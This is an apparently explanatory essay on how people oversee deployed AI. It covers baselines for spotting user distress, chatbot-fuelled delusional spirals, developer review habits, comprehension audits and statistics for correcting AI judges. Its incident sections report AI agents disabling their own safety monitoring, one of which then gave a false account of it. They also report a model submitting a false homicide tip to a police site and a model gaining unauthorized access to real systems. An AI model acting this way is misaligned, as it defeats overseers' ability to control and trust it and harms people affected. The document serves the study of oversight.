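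Suppose chatbot users send 20 messages a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Ines usually sends 60 a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and Tom sends 15, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how many standard deviations from normal each is on two days.

| | Compared with the population | Compared with their own past |
|---|---|---|
| Ines sends 60 messages | 2 above | At her average |
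| Tom sends 60 messages | 2 above | 9 above |
| Ines sends 15 messages | 0.25 below | 4.5 below |
| Tom sends 15 messages | 0.25 below | At his average |

An overseer with only the population baseline has to treat Ines and Tom alike. A threshold of three standard deviations misses both on the day they each send 60 messages. A threshold of one and a half flags both, but it also flags Ines nearly every other day. The personal baselines show that 60 messages is four times Tom's norm, and that something may also have changed for Ines on the day she sends only 15. They don't show what has changed, so the overseer still can't tell whether Tom is in a crisis or has a thesis due on Friday.

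Personal baselines fail when change is gradual. If Tom's messages increase by 5% a week, he will reach 60 a day in about 28 weeks. A detector that compares each day with the previous four weeks will never show him more than about 13% above normal. SRI's intrusion detector had the same weakness. Comparing Tom with an older record of himself would solve this, and so would comparing him with the population baseline, which doesn't change as he does. A new user has no past to compare with, so the overseer has to start with the population baseline anyway.

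### What builds up over months

Message counts are a crude measure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what people and chatbots wrote to each other. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, marking, for example, where a user expressed a delusion or a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

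Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a reviewer who read only one would usually see very little of the history. One user had a chatbot write a ritual message that was supposed to preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it as they went. In a single conversation this could pass for role-play, but the repetition suggests that the user believed in it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which used nearly the same logs to estimate how long each message's influence lasts, reports that some of the delusions did apparently begin as role-play or fiction.

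In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so, and the effect then fades. A chatbot's effect on its own later messages takes about two and a half of its turns to halve. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every turn, each new effect arrives before the earlier ones have faded. With a decay rate of 0.27 per turn, the total levels off at

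1 / (1 − e^(−0.27)) ≈ 4.2

times the effect of one message. A user's effect on the chatbot is much stronger at first but halves in less than half a turn, so it builds up to only about 1.3 times the effect of one message. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of all. An evaluator who rates one reply at a time can't see this build-up, and might give the tenth such reply the same rating as the first.

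These studies show what a record can reveal about people already known to have been harmed, but not how well it would identify such people among millions of users. All 19 people reported harm, so the studies have no unharmed users to use in calculating a false alarm rate. When Mehta and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human judgments, about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not delusional by those judgments. The order of the messages also can't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions.

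*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of simulated users. A language model imitated Reddit users over 34 turns of conversation with a chatbot. Delusion-related language increased when the model imitated people who had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, but stayed level or declined when it imitated people who had not. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the user's language was. This suggests that even one number about a person's recent state could make a chatbot's replies safer, although an imitation based on five old posts may not react as a person would.

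*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models on the same 30-message script, in which a user gradually moves from mild, odd experiences into psychosis. Each reply may look harmless even though the conversation as a whole shows the user's decline.

A record is useful only if the system acts on it well. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people and gave the assistant a memory. Halfway through 60 sessions, each simulated user had a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts. Afterwards, the assistant often recommended steps that the user wasn't ready for, especially when recovery had stalled. Its advice was rarely harmful in itself, but it often left out things that clinicians would expect, such as following up later. An evaluator needs the record to notice a missing follow-up, because no single reply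 would show it.

### The privacy cost of a personal record

The facts that make a personal baseline useful are often the ones people least want others to have. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Even after the researchers removed messages in which users described themselves, a language model could usually work out a user's country and gender from the rest of the history.

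The model took half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in another country and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An overseer that relied on such guesses would have a wrong baseline for many of the people who most need a correct one. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's users, conversations with people over 35 were more likely to be reclassified as high-risk once the judge knew the user's profile. Those profiles came from what users had said or clearly implied, which should be safer than guessing from style, but the researchers didn't report how accurate the profiles were.

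The argument for keeping a record is that the company often has the information already. The user with the abdominal surgery had told ChatGPT about it, and a short note could have prevented dangerous advice. The argument against is that a list of someone's illnesses, debts and crises is much easier to misuse than the same facts scattered over thousands of messages. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies share chat logs with researchers, keep them under court orders and prepare them for advertising. Mehta and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could help someone find and exploit vulnerable users, or lead a company to restrict accounts because of false labels. They consider their labelling system unfit for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement.

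A record can be much smaller than a full history. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model to yes-or-no labels without using the text, so a company could in principle keep the labels for monitoring and delete the messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that expire, or that stay on the user's device or under the user's control. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" in ChatGPT, which carry earlier signs of danger into later conversations. Mental health experts helped the company decide when to create a summary and how long the model should use it.

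A chatbot could also ask for the fact it needs and then forget the answer. One question about past eating disorders would have been enough for the 17-year-old, if she answered it honestly. Afrasyab tested a prompt that made four models list what information was missing before they answered clinical questions. The share of answers in which the models asked for missing information rose from 11% to 64%. But the models also held back when they had all the information they needed, and the share of these cases they diagnosed correctly fell from 80% to 50%. The drop ranged from almost nothing for GPT-5.5 to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it isn't an inevitable result of asking.

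Asking users about their circumstances works for facts they know and are willing to share, such as an operation or a debt, so a permanent record is hard to justify for these. Asking works much less well for a delusion that has grown over several months, because the user may sincerely answer that nothing has changed. Delusions are the strongest case for keeping a record, but they also carry the greatest risk of harm from a false label, so a human should review the evidence before a company acts against a user.

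## How people oversee deployed AI agents in unfamiliar situations

People who supervise AI agents at work decide for themselves what to look at and for how long, whereas in experiments on human judges the researchers decide this. They usually have other work to do, and often nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise agents.

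The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and thirteen had been programming for at least seven years. Most worked for well-resourced technology companies, twelve of them for the same company as the researchers. The developers were probably better prepared to oversee an agent than most people are.

### What developers check

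Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. This gave them their own baseline. For example, a developer who has decided what a function should receive and return can check the result against that, however the agent writes the function.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they did notice trouble during a run, it was often because the run had lasted unusually long or taken unusually many turns. One developer had seen agents start "doing random things" after half an hour or an hour. Like the detectors that learn from an agent's logs, this cue requires only an idea of what a normal run looks like.

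The developers mostly described reviewing finished work. Some read every line of code that would join a larger system. But agents produce a lot of code, and developers took a long time to understand code they hadn't written. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that saved effort. The table adds the baseline that each seems to rely on.

| Rule of thumb | Baseline | When it misleads |
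|---|---|---|
| The plan shows what the agent did | The agreed plan | The agent departed from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | The results the tests expect | The tests are wrong or leave something out |
| A quick look will reveal problems | A sense of what such work usually looks like | The fault is subtle or the work unfamiliar |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | None | The agent is wrong |

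The first three rules are only as reliable as their baselines. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted. But developers also used tests that an agent had written. If the agent misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding and let incorrect code pass.

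The fourth rule is deference to the model. One developer said that when faced with an unfamiliar code library, they usually had to trust the model. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," this developer said, adding that they had reviewed every line and the code "looked legit". General programming experience would expose some errors, but a mistake specific to Go could look ordinary to someone new to the language.

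A third developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If the second agent is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, this falls to 88%. Someone who doesn't know the subject will find it hard to tell which case applies.

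### Overseers who did the whole job again

People who lack a baseline don't always respond by deferring. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people with grading experience, six in computer science and six in psychology. The participants received two exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution, and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check whether the AI had graded correctly.

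Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's, although they had only 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. All four groups later called this inefficient, and one participant complained that "you still had to read everything."

These overseers had a good baseline for the students' answers, since they knew the subject and had the sample solution, but they had no baseline for the AI grader. They didn't know whether it tended to be generous, to reject unusual but correct solutions, or to do worse on one exercise than on the other. Someone who knew its usual errors could have started with the answers most likely to be misgraded. Without that knowledge, any of the 82 grades might be wrong, so the participants created a baseline by grading the answers themselves. One of them said that it was difficult to focus on overseeing because "you don't have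 much information about the system".

Other explanations are plausible. Another participant said that the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits, and some felt that a human ought to be responsible for a student's grade. The workshops can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by giving half of the participants a list of the AI's usual errors and seeing whether they still regraded everything.

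On reflection, the participants preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking answers with zero or full points and answers unlike any other, because they guessed that the AI would grade these less accurately. One group suggested looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, which has a firmer basis because those errors would do the most harm. Other participants wanted to start with the grades about which the AI was least confident. That helps only if the AI is more often right when it is more confident, and one developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident.

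Unlike the developer who was new to Go, the graders knew how to do the job themselves, so they could redo it. Regrading is a real check, but it uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save. Experience with a particular AI offers an option between redoing its work and being unable to check it. One developer had developed a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. But this familiarity requires repeated work of the same kind, with visible results, so it is least available in new situations.

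### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was labelled as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the website's records.

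CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, most of the delay came from slow detection, and Anthropic warned the police less than three weeks after the discovery.

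Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of conduct, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

A person reading the record of this run would hardly have needed a special baseline to notice the problem, since most people know that a model with no knowledge of a murder shouldn't send the police a tip about it. More likely, the problem went unnoticed because nobody read the record for two months, which is a failure of monitoring.

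A missing baseline may still help explain why automated monitoring didn't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that searched transcripts of recent evaluations for escapes from the test environment and for mistakes in its set-up. It also describes a classifier that blocks models from escaping or using internet access they weren't expected to have. A form submitted on an ordinary page, in a task that apparently called for live web pages, fits none of these descriptions. A detector of unusual behaviour might have missed it too, because filling in forms is normal for an agent that carries out tasks on random websites. The detector would have to identify the form's purpose to distinguish a murder tip from a newsletter sign-up.

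### Conduct that OpenAI could not explain

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring and that one of them later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026) adds that this happened during two coding tasks, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and planned stricter safety requirements.

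A fixed rule that agents must leave their monitoring alone is enough for an overseer to object when they weaken it, even without a record of normal behaviour. But the overseer still doesn't know why the agents did it. An agent might weaken a monitor because it is too determined to finish its task or because it is trying to avoid oversight, and the two would call for different remedies. Investigators would need earlier cases with known causes to tell the two causes apart. They can't rely on the agent's own explanation, because one agent gave a false account of its actions.

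### Examining the people who approve the work

When agents do most of the work on a research project, the people who approve it may not know enough to object. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.

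As a remedy, they propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, study its code and records, and then question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those people could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer. Between them, they would have to explain in depth how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They would also need a good grasp of the findings and any anomalies, but wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the industry can.

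A single critical gap in understanding would mean a failing grade. The team would then stop developing that piece of work, and the company would pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors confirmed that the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would withdraw the affected releases. A smaller gap would mean a conditional pass with a deadline. If the team didn't attend the meeting in time, the work would be on hold until it did.

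The case of the developer who released the Go feature shows what such an audit could add. A log of code reviews would have recorded that a person had read every line, but an auditor who asked how the code could fail might have found that this reading had established little.

No company has yet tried these audits, so the evidence for them is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed code changes from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use.

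Over the same period, the amount of code from regular contributors who showed signs of using AI roughly tripled. With 36% as many comments per line, that comes to about the same number of comments as before. This calculation is crude because it combines a median for contributors with a rate for all changes together, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading the same attention over more code rather than losing interest. It doesn't show that they understand less, since AI-written code might contain fewer problems worth a comment.

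The audits would cover only a sample of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate f is 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. This assumes that the auditors recognize every failure they examine. If they recognize only half, the effective rate is 5%, and they need 45 audits for the same chance.

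Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits, which would measure how often the auditors agree but wouldn't halt any work. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect that they didn't. An overseer with no known bad cases has the same problem. The pilot could create some by including a few people who had only read a summary of the work, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people passed, the audit would be too easy.

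An audit checks that people have some of the knowledge they would need to notice what is wrong with the work, but it can't guarantee that even those who understand it will notice.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Neither interviews nor incident reports can show how often oversight fails. Developers can describe only the mistakes they noticed, and those who trust an agent because they don't know the subject are the least likely to notice any. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which were easier to review and required less monitoring. These developers' habits may work less well on longer tasks.

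Published incidents are failures that somebody found and a company chose to disclose. A company that searches harder will find more, so a rising count could mean worse agents or better monitoring. Agents that weaken their own monitoring could lower the count.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. In all four cases, Claude was supposed to be working in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. A reviewer who believed the tests were offline would have had a wrong baseline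 rather than no baseline, and could have mistaken a real break-in for a successful exercise.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first scan would also miss any failure that showed no sign of internet access.

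Planting failures would give a better estimate. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which an organization directs an AI to subvert its research and checks whether the usual oversight catches it. If overseers caught 30 of 40 planted failures and found six real ones in the same period, there were probably about eight real ones in all. That estimate assumes real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones, but real ones may well be harder. An organization also can't plant a kind of failure that nobody there has thought of.

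## Building a reference from a small number of labelled cases

Planted failures are one way to measure how much an overseer misses. Another is to have someone who knows the subject label a small sample of real cases as good or bad. The labelled sample shows how often a judge goes wrong, which also matters for the thousands of cases nobody has labelled, whereas a human-written answer key helps only with the questions it covers.

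### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of a large batch of answers. An expert labels a sample of them, and the labels show that the judge passes 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If t is the true share of good answers in the batch, then

0.80 = t × 0.95 + (1 − t) × 0.40

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (observed pass rate − pass rate of bad answers) / (pass rate of good answers − pass rate of bad answers)

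t = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. A judge with these error rates overstates the share of good answers in any batch where that share is below 89%. It also makes differences between batches look smaller. If one batch has ten percentage points more good answers than another, its pass rate is only 5.5 points higher.

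The corrected figure describes the batch as a whole and doesn't identify the bad answers in it, but we can use it to work out how far to trust a pass from this judge. Of the answers the judge passes, 0.73 × 0.95 / 0.80, or about 86%, are good.

### What 200 labels are worth

Any uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates carries over into the correction. Suppose the expert labels 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge grades a practically unlimited number. The table gives the 95% margin of error for three ways of using the labels, calculated for the judge above.

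| Use of the 200 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the good answers among them and ignore the judge | ±6.2 points |
| Measure the judge's error rates and correct its pass rate | ±8.0 points |
| Combine the count with the judge's verdicts | ±4.9 points |

Here the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge, because dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error in the measured rates. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat a plain count of the same number of human labels. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognizing good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than the plain count. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough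 on another test, AlpacaEval.

The combined method starts from the count and adjusts it for luck in the sample. If 70% of the labelled answers are good, and the judge passed 78% of them but 80% of the whole batch, the sample was probably a little harder than the batch. The estimate therefore rises by part of the difference:

0.70 + 0.68 × (0.80 − 0.78) ≈ 0.71

The factor of 0.68 depends on how closely the judge agrees with the expert. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the expert's, the factor is zero and the estimate is just the plain count. Using this judge makes 200 expert labels as informative as about 320 would be alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human scores, which makes each human label as informative as about one and a half. The judge in this example is slightly below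 that threshold, at 0.375.

The plain correction is still useful when the labelled answers are not a random sample of the batch. An older labelled set might contain far more bad answers than the new batch, so its share of bad answers would be a poor estimate for the batch, but the judge's error rates may still apply. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with labelled sets whose share of good answers differed from the batch's 51%. The correction stayed within 0.7 points of the true share on average. The paper's own method, which normally needs fewer labels, was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the labelled answers were good.

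### Setting limits on the judge's errors

With only a few dozen labels, the judge's measured error rates can be far from the truth. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labels to set limits on these rates. They then estimate the share of bad answers and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the combination within those limits that makes all the labels and verdicts most probable. If the judge caught 12 of 20 bad answers, for example, the method allows only hit rates between roughly 47% and 71%, a range with a 75% chance of containing the true rate.

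One range in four will miss the true value, so the method accepts some bias in return for steadier estimates. If a limit is wrong and stays fixed, more data can't remove the resulting bias. When bad answers are rare, errors in the false alarm rate matter most. If 5% of answers are bad, an error in the false alarm rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the hit rate.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the limits reduced the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) by up to about 9%. A version that makes separate estimates for answers on which the judge is more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. Because this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the gains are equivalent to having up to 10% and 43% more labels. They were largest when labels were scarcest.

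### Panels of judges

An overseer could also use several AI judges, but then needs labels to learn how to combine their verdicts. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared two approaches on four benchmarks with up to seven judges. The simple approach averages or weights the verdicts. The flexible one records how often the answer was good for each combination of verdicts. Seven judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 128 combinations, so 50 labels leave most of them with no data.

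The simple approach had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them by a clear margin. The table had the lower error in an artificial task where the right answer depended on a particular interaction among six judges. Its error on that task fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the labels covered every combination, which took up to 512 labels.

The study gives no single number of labels that is enough. These are the errors of the simple approach with the smallest and largest sets of labels for fitting:

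| Benchmark | Fewest labels | Error | Most labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.0238 | 800 | 0.0225 |
| Arena100K | 50 | 0.2383 | 400 | 0.2324 |
| SummEval | 32 | 0.0511 | 800 | 0.0435 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.2285 | 300 | 0.1857 |

On RewardBench, 16 times as many labels reduced the error by only about 5%, while on LLMBar 15 times as many reduced it by 19%. The small label counts also somewhat understate how many labels were used, because Zhu and colleagues used more, another 600 on RewardBench, to rank the judges and choose the final method. As a default, they suggest using a quarter of the labels to rank judges, half for fitting and a quarter to choose the method.

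### Specialists who can only say "not this one"

Some questions draw on so many fields that no single person can label the answers. A cardiologist who can't diagnose an illness may still be sure that it is not a heart condition. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from such exclusions.

Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the organizers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the organizers have a full label, and if not, they can exclude one option. Because they chose the specialist at random, the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

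Let A be the model's accuracy, and q the share of these exclusions in which the model had picked the excluded option. The model can do that only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. When it is wrong, the excluded option matches its choice one time in K − 1. So

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and q = 0.1, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, even though nobody has identified any of the correct answers.

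An exclusion carries less information than a full label, so the estimate is less certain. With 100 cases, the standard errors are

full labels: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

exclusions: 3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.09

The 95% margins are about 9 points and 18 points. Matching the precision of 100 full labels would take 100 × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. Here that is about 386. The number rises quickly with more options and a weaker model, reaching 7,100 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

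If the organizers ask one specialist about each of 400 four-option questions, they can expect about 100 full labels and 300 exclusions. Together, these give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the AI's accuracy is 70%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks. With 300 exclusions on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, it estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 77.0%, close to the 78.0% the model scored on the full set, but with a standard deviation of 8 points. They also chose two tasks that resemble a division of labour among specialists: assigning Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, and assigning medical abstracts to a type of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracy and its standard deviation.

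| Task | Full labels only | Exclusions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

There were 15 exclusions for every full label in the financial task, yet they reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

In the final experiment, the team used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The search tried different ways of organizing a model's work and kept those that scored well. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. However, the team scored candidates both by the raw share of exclusions avoided and by the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever version performed better.

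The researchers generated the exclusions in all of these experiments from answer keys, without specialists, so every exclusion was correct. Specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies the resulting error in q by K − 1. If 2% of exclusions in the four-option example ruled out the right answer, q would rise to 0.112 and the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 66%.

Choosing the specialist at random matters even more. Hospitals normally send a case to the specialist whose field looks most relevant, so the excluded options would tend to be tempting ones that a model might also choose. If the excluded option matched half of the model's wrong answers instead of a third, q would be 0.15 and the estimate would be 55%.

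The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions could take this form, such as which part of a large system contains a bug, since the engineers responsible for each part may be able to rule that part out. This is plausible when there is a single bug in a single part, but a program may have several bugs, or one that arises only when two parts interact.

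### Scored examples in the judge's instructions

Another use for a few labelled cases is to show them to the judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests this on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers to each question from 1 to 10 and succeeds if the best answer gets the highest score. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded, using either one score per answer or the average of eight.

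| Instructions | One score | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a poor answer and its score as an example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a sentence on what matters in this kind of task | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Other kinds of example helped a little less, and an example from a different subject worked about as well as one from the same subject. The example therefore probably helped the judge use the scale more consistently without teaching it anything about the subject. Averaging eight scores removes most of the same noise, which would explain why adding an example gave no further improvement when scores were averaged.

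The example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself, so it contained no human knowledge that the judge lacked. Human labels may do more. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes AI-written programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, probably because they showed where one grade ends and the next begins, which written guidelines don't settle. The same labels also improved ordinary AI judges. The choice of passages to label mattered more than the number of labels.

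### Labelling the most suspicious cases

An anomaly detector must rely on assumptions about what bad cases look like, and labels can replace some of those assumptions. Pimentel and colleagues had a detector pick the ten most suspicious cases, gave it the correct label for each, retrained it and repeated. They tested two detectors on mislabelled zeros among handwritten digits. With feedback, both found almost all of the zeros within 800 guesses, although one of them, an autoencoder, had found only 30 without it.

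The gains carried over to 11 collections of real anomalies, where the autoencoder's average F1 score rose from about 0.22 to 0.68. On a large collection of forest records in which fewer than 1% of cases were anomalies, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.86.

Feedback helps only after the detector has found at least one bad case. In one run with pictures of clothing, the first 5,000 images the autoencoder picked were all normal, so feedback could not improve its picks during that time. The experiments also used labels known to be correct, and Pimentel and colleagues left the effect of expert mistakes for later work.

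Labels collected this way are not suitable for measuring how well the detector works, because they cover only cases it already flagged as suspicious and can't show how many bad cases it misses. To estimate that number, an overseer has to use some of the labels on randomly chosen cases.

### Who can supply the labels

All these methods need labels from someone who can recognize a bad case. The shop owner could correct an AI judge's verdicts on booking programs with 200 labels, but would have to pay a security specialist for them. Asking another AI for the labels is cheaper but tends to fail on the cases that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in a set of sentence pairs, where one sentence in each pair is supposed to be more grammatical. Native speakers disagreed with the official answer for 5.5%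 of the English pairs. A single native speaker found 47% of these pairs, while the AI validators found 9% to 20%. The validators still looked accurate overall because nearly all the official answers were right.

Even people who know the subject may disagree. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a correction worked reliably only for qualities that human raters scored consistently. For the other qualities, the correction changed depending on which rater was used.

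The labelled cases must also resemble the cases the overseer cares about. Suppose the expert labels only easy answers, on which the judge passes 95% of good work and 40% of bad work. On hard answers, the judge passes 90% of good work and 70% of bad work, and only 40% of the hard answers are good. The judge will then pass

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 78%

of them. The correction with the error rates from the easy answers gives

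(0.78 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 69%

although the true figure is 40%. Labelling more easy answers would only make the wrong figure more precise. With the right error rates, the formula gives (0.78 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 40%, but the small denominator turns each point of error in the observed rate into five.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar mismatch between two models that answered the same biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It also passed more than 60% of each model's wrong answers.

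| Estimate of accuracy | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with labels for Qwen's answers only | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Count combined with verdicts, with labels for both models | 80.7% | 65.8% |

The corrected comparison was much worse than the one based on raw pass rates. It put the better model about 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that ruled out a tie. Dividing the same number of labels between the two models gave the right order but exaggerated the gap. A company that reuses its old labels after switching to a new model risks the same mistake.

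A small check can reveal a mismatch. Suppose an expert labels answers to hard questions until 20 bad ones turn up, and the judge has passed 14 of them. A judge that passes 40% of bad answers would pass 14 or more out of 20 less than 1% of the time, so the overseer should stop using the 40% figure. But the check requires an expert who can recognize a bad answer to a hard question, and such experts are scarcest where the AI is most capable.

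## Teaching overseers what normal looks like

If too few experts can check an AI's hardest work, one response is to train more people. They might learn what normal looks like from written instructions, examples, practice with feedback or long exposure to an AI's output. Much of the evidence comes from the simple task of telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Researchers always know the right answer, so they can measure how much people learn. The task isn't oversight, though, because people can identify who wrote a text without knowing whether it is accurate.

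### Instructions and a few examples

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues gave 780 people recruited online five short passages each from stories, local news or recipes. People had written about half, and the language model GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3 had written the rest. Participants identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 but only 49.9% when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

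The participants had read human writing all their lives, but many had a wrong idea of what machines write. They paid most attention to spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well. They disagreed about whether a formal tone was a sign of a machine or a person.

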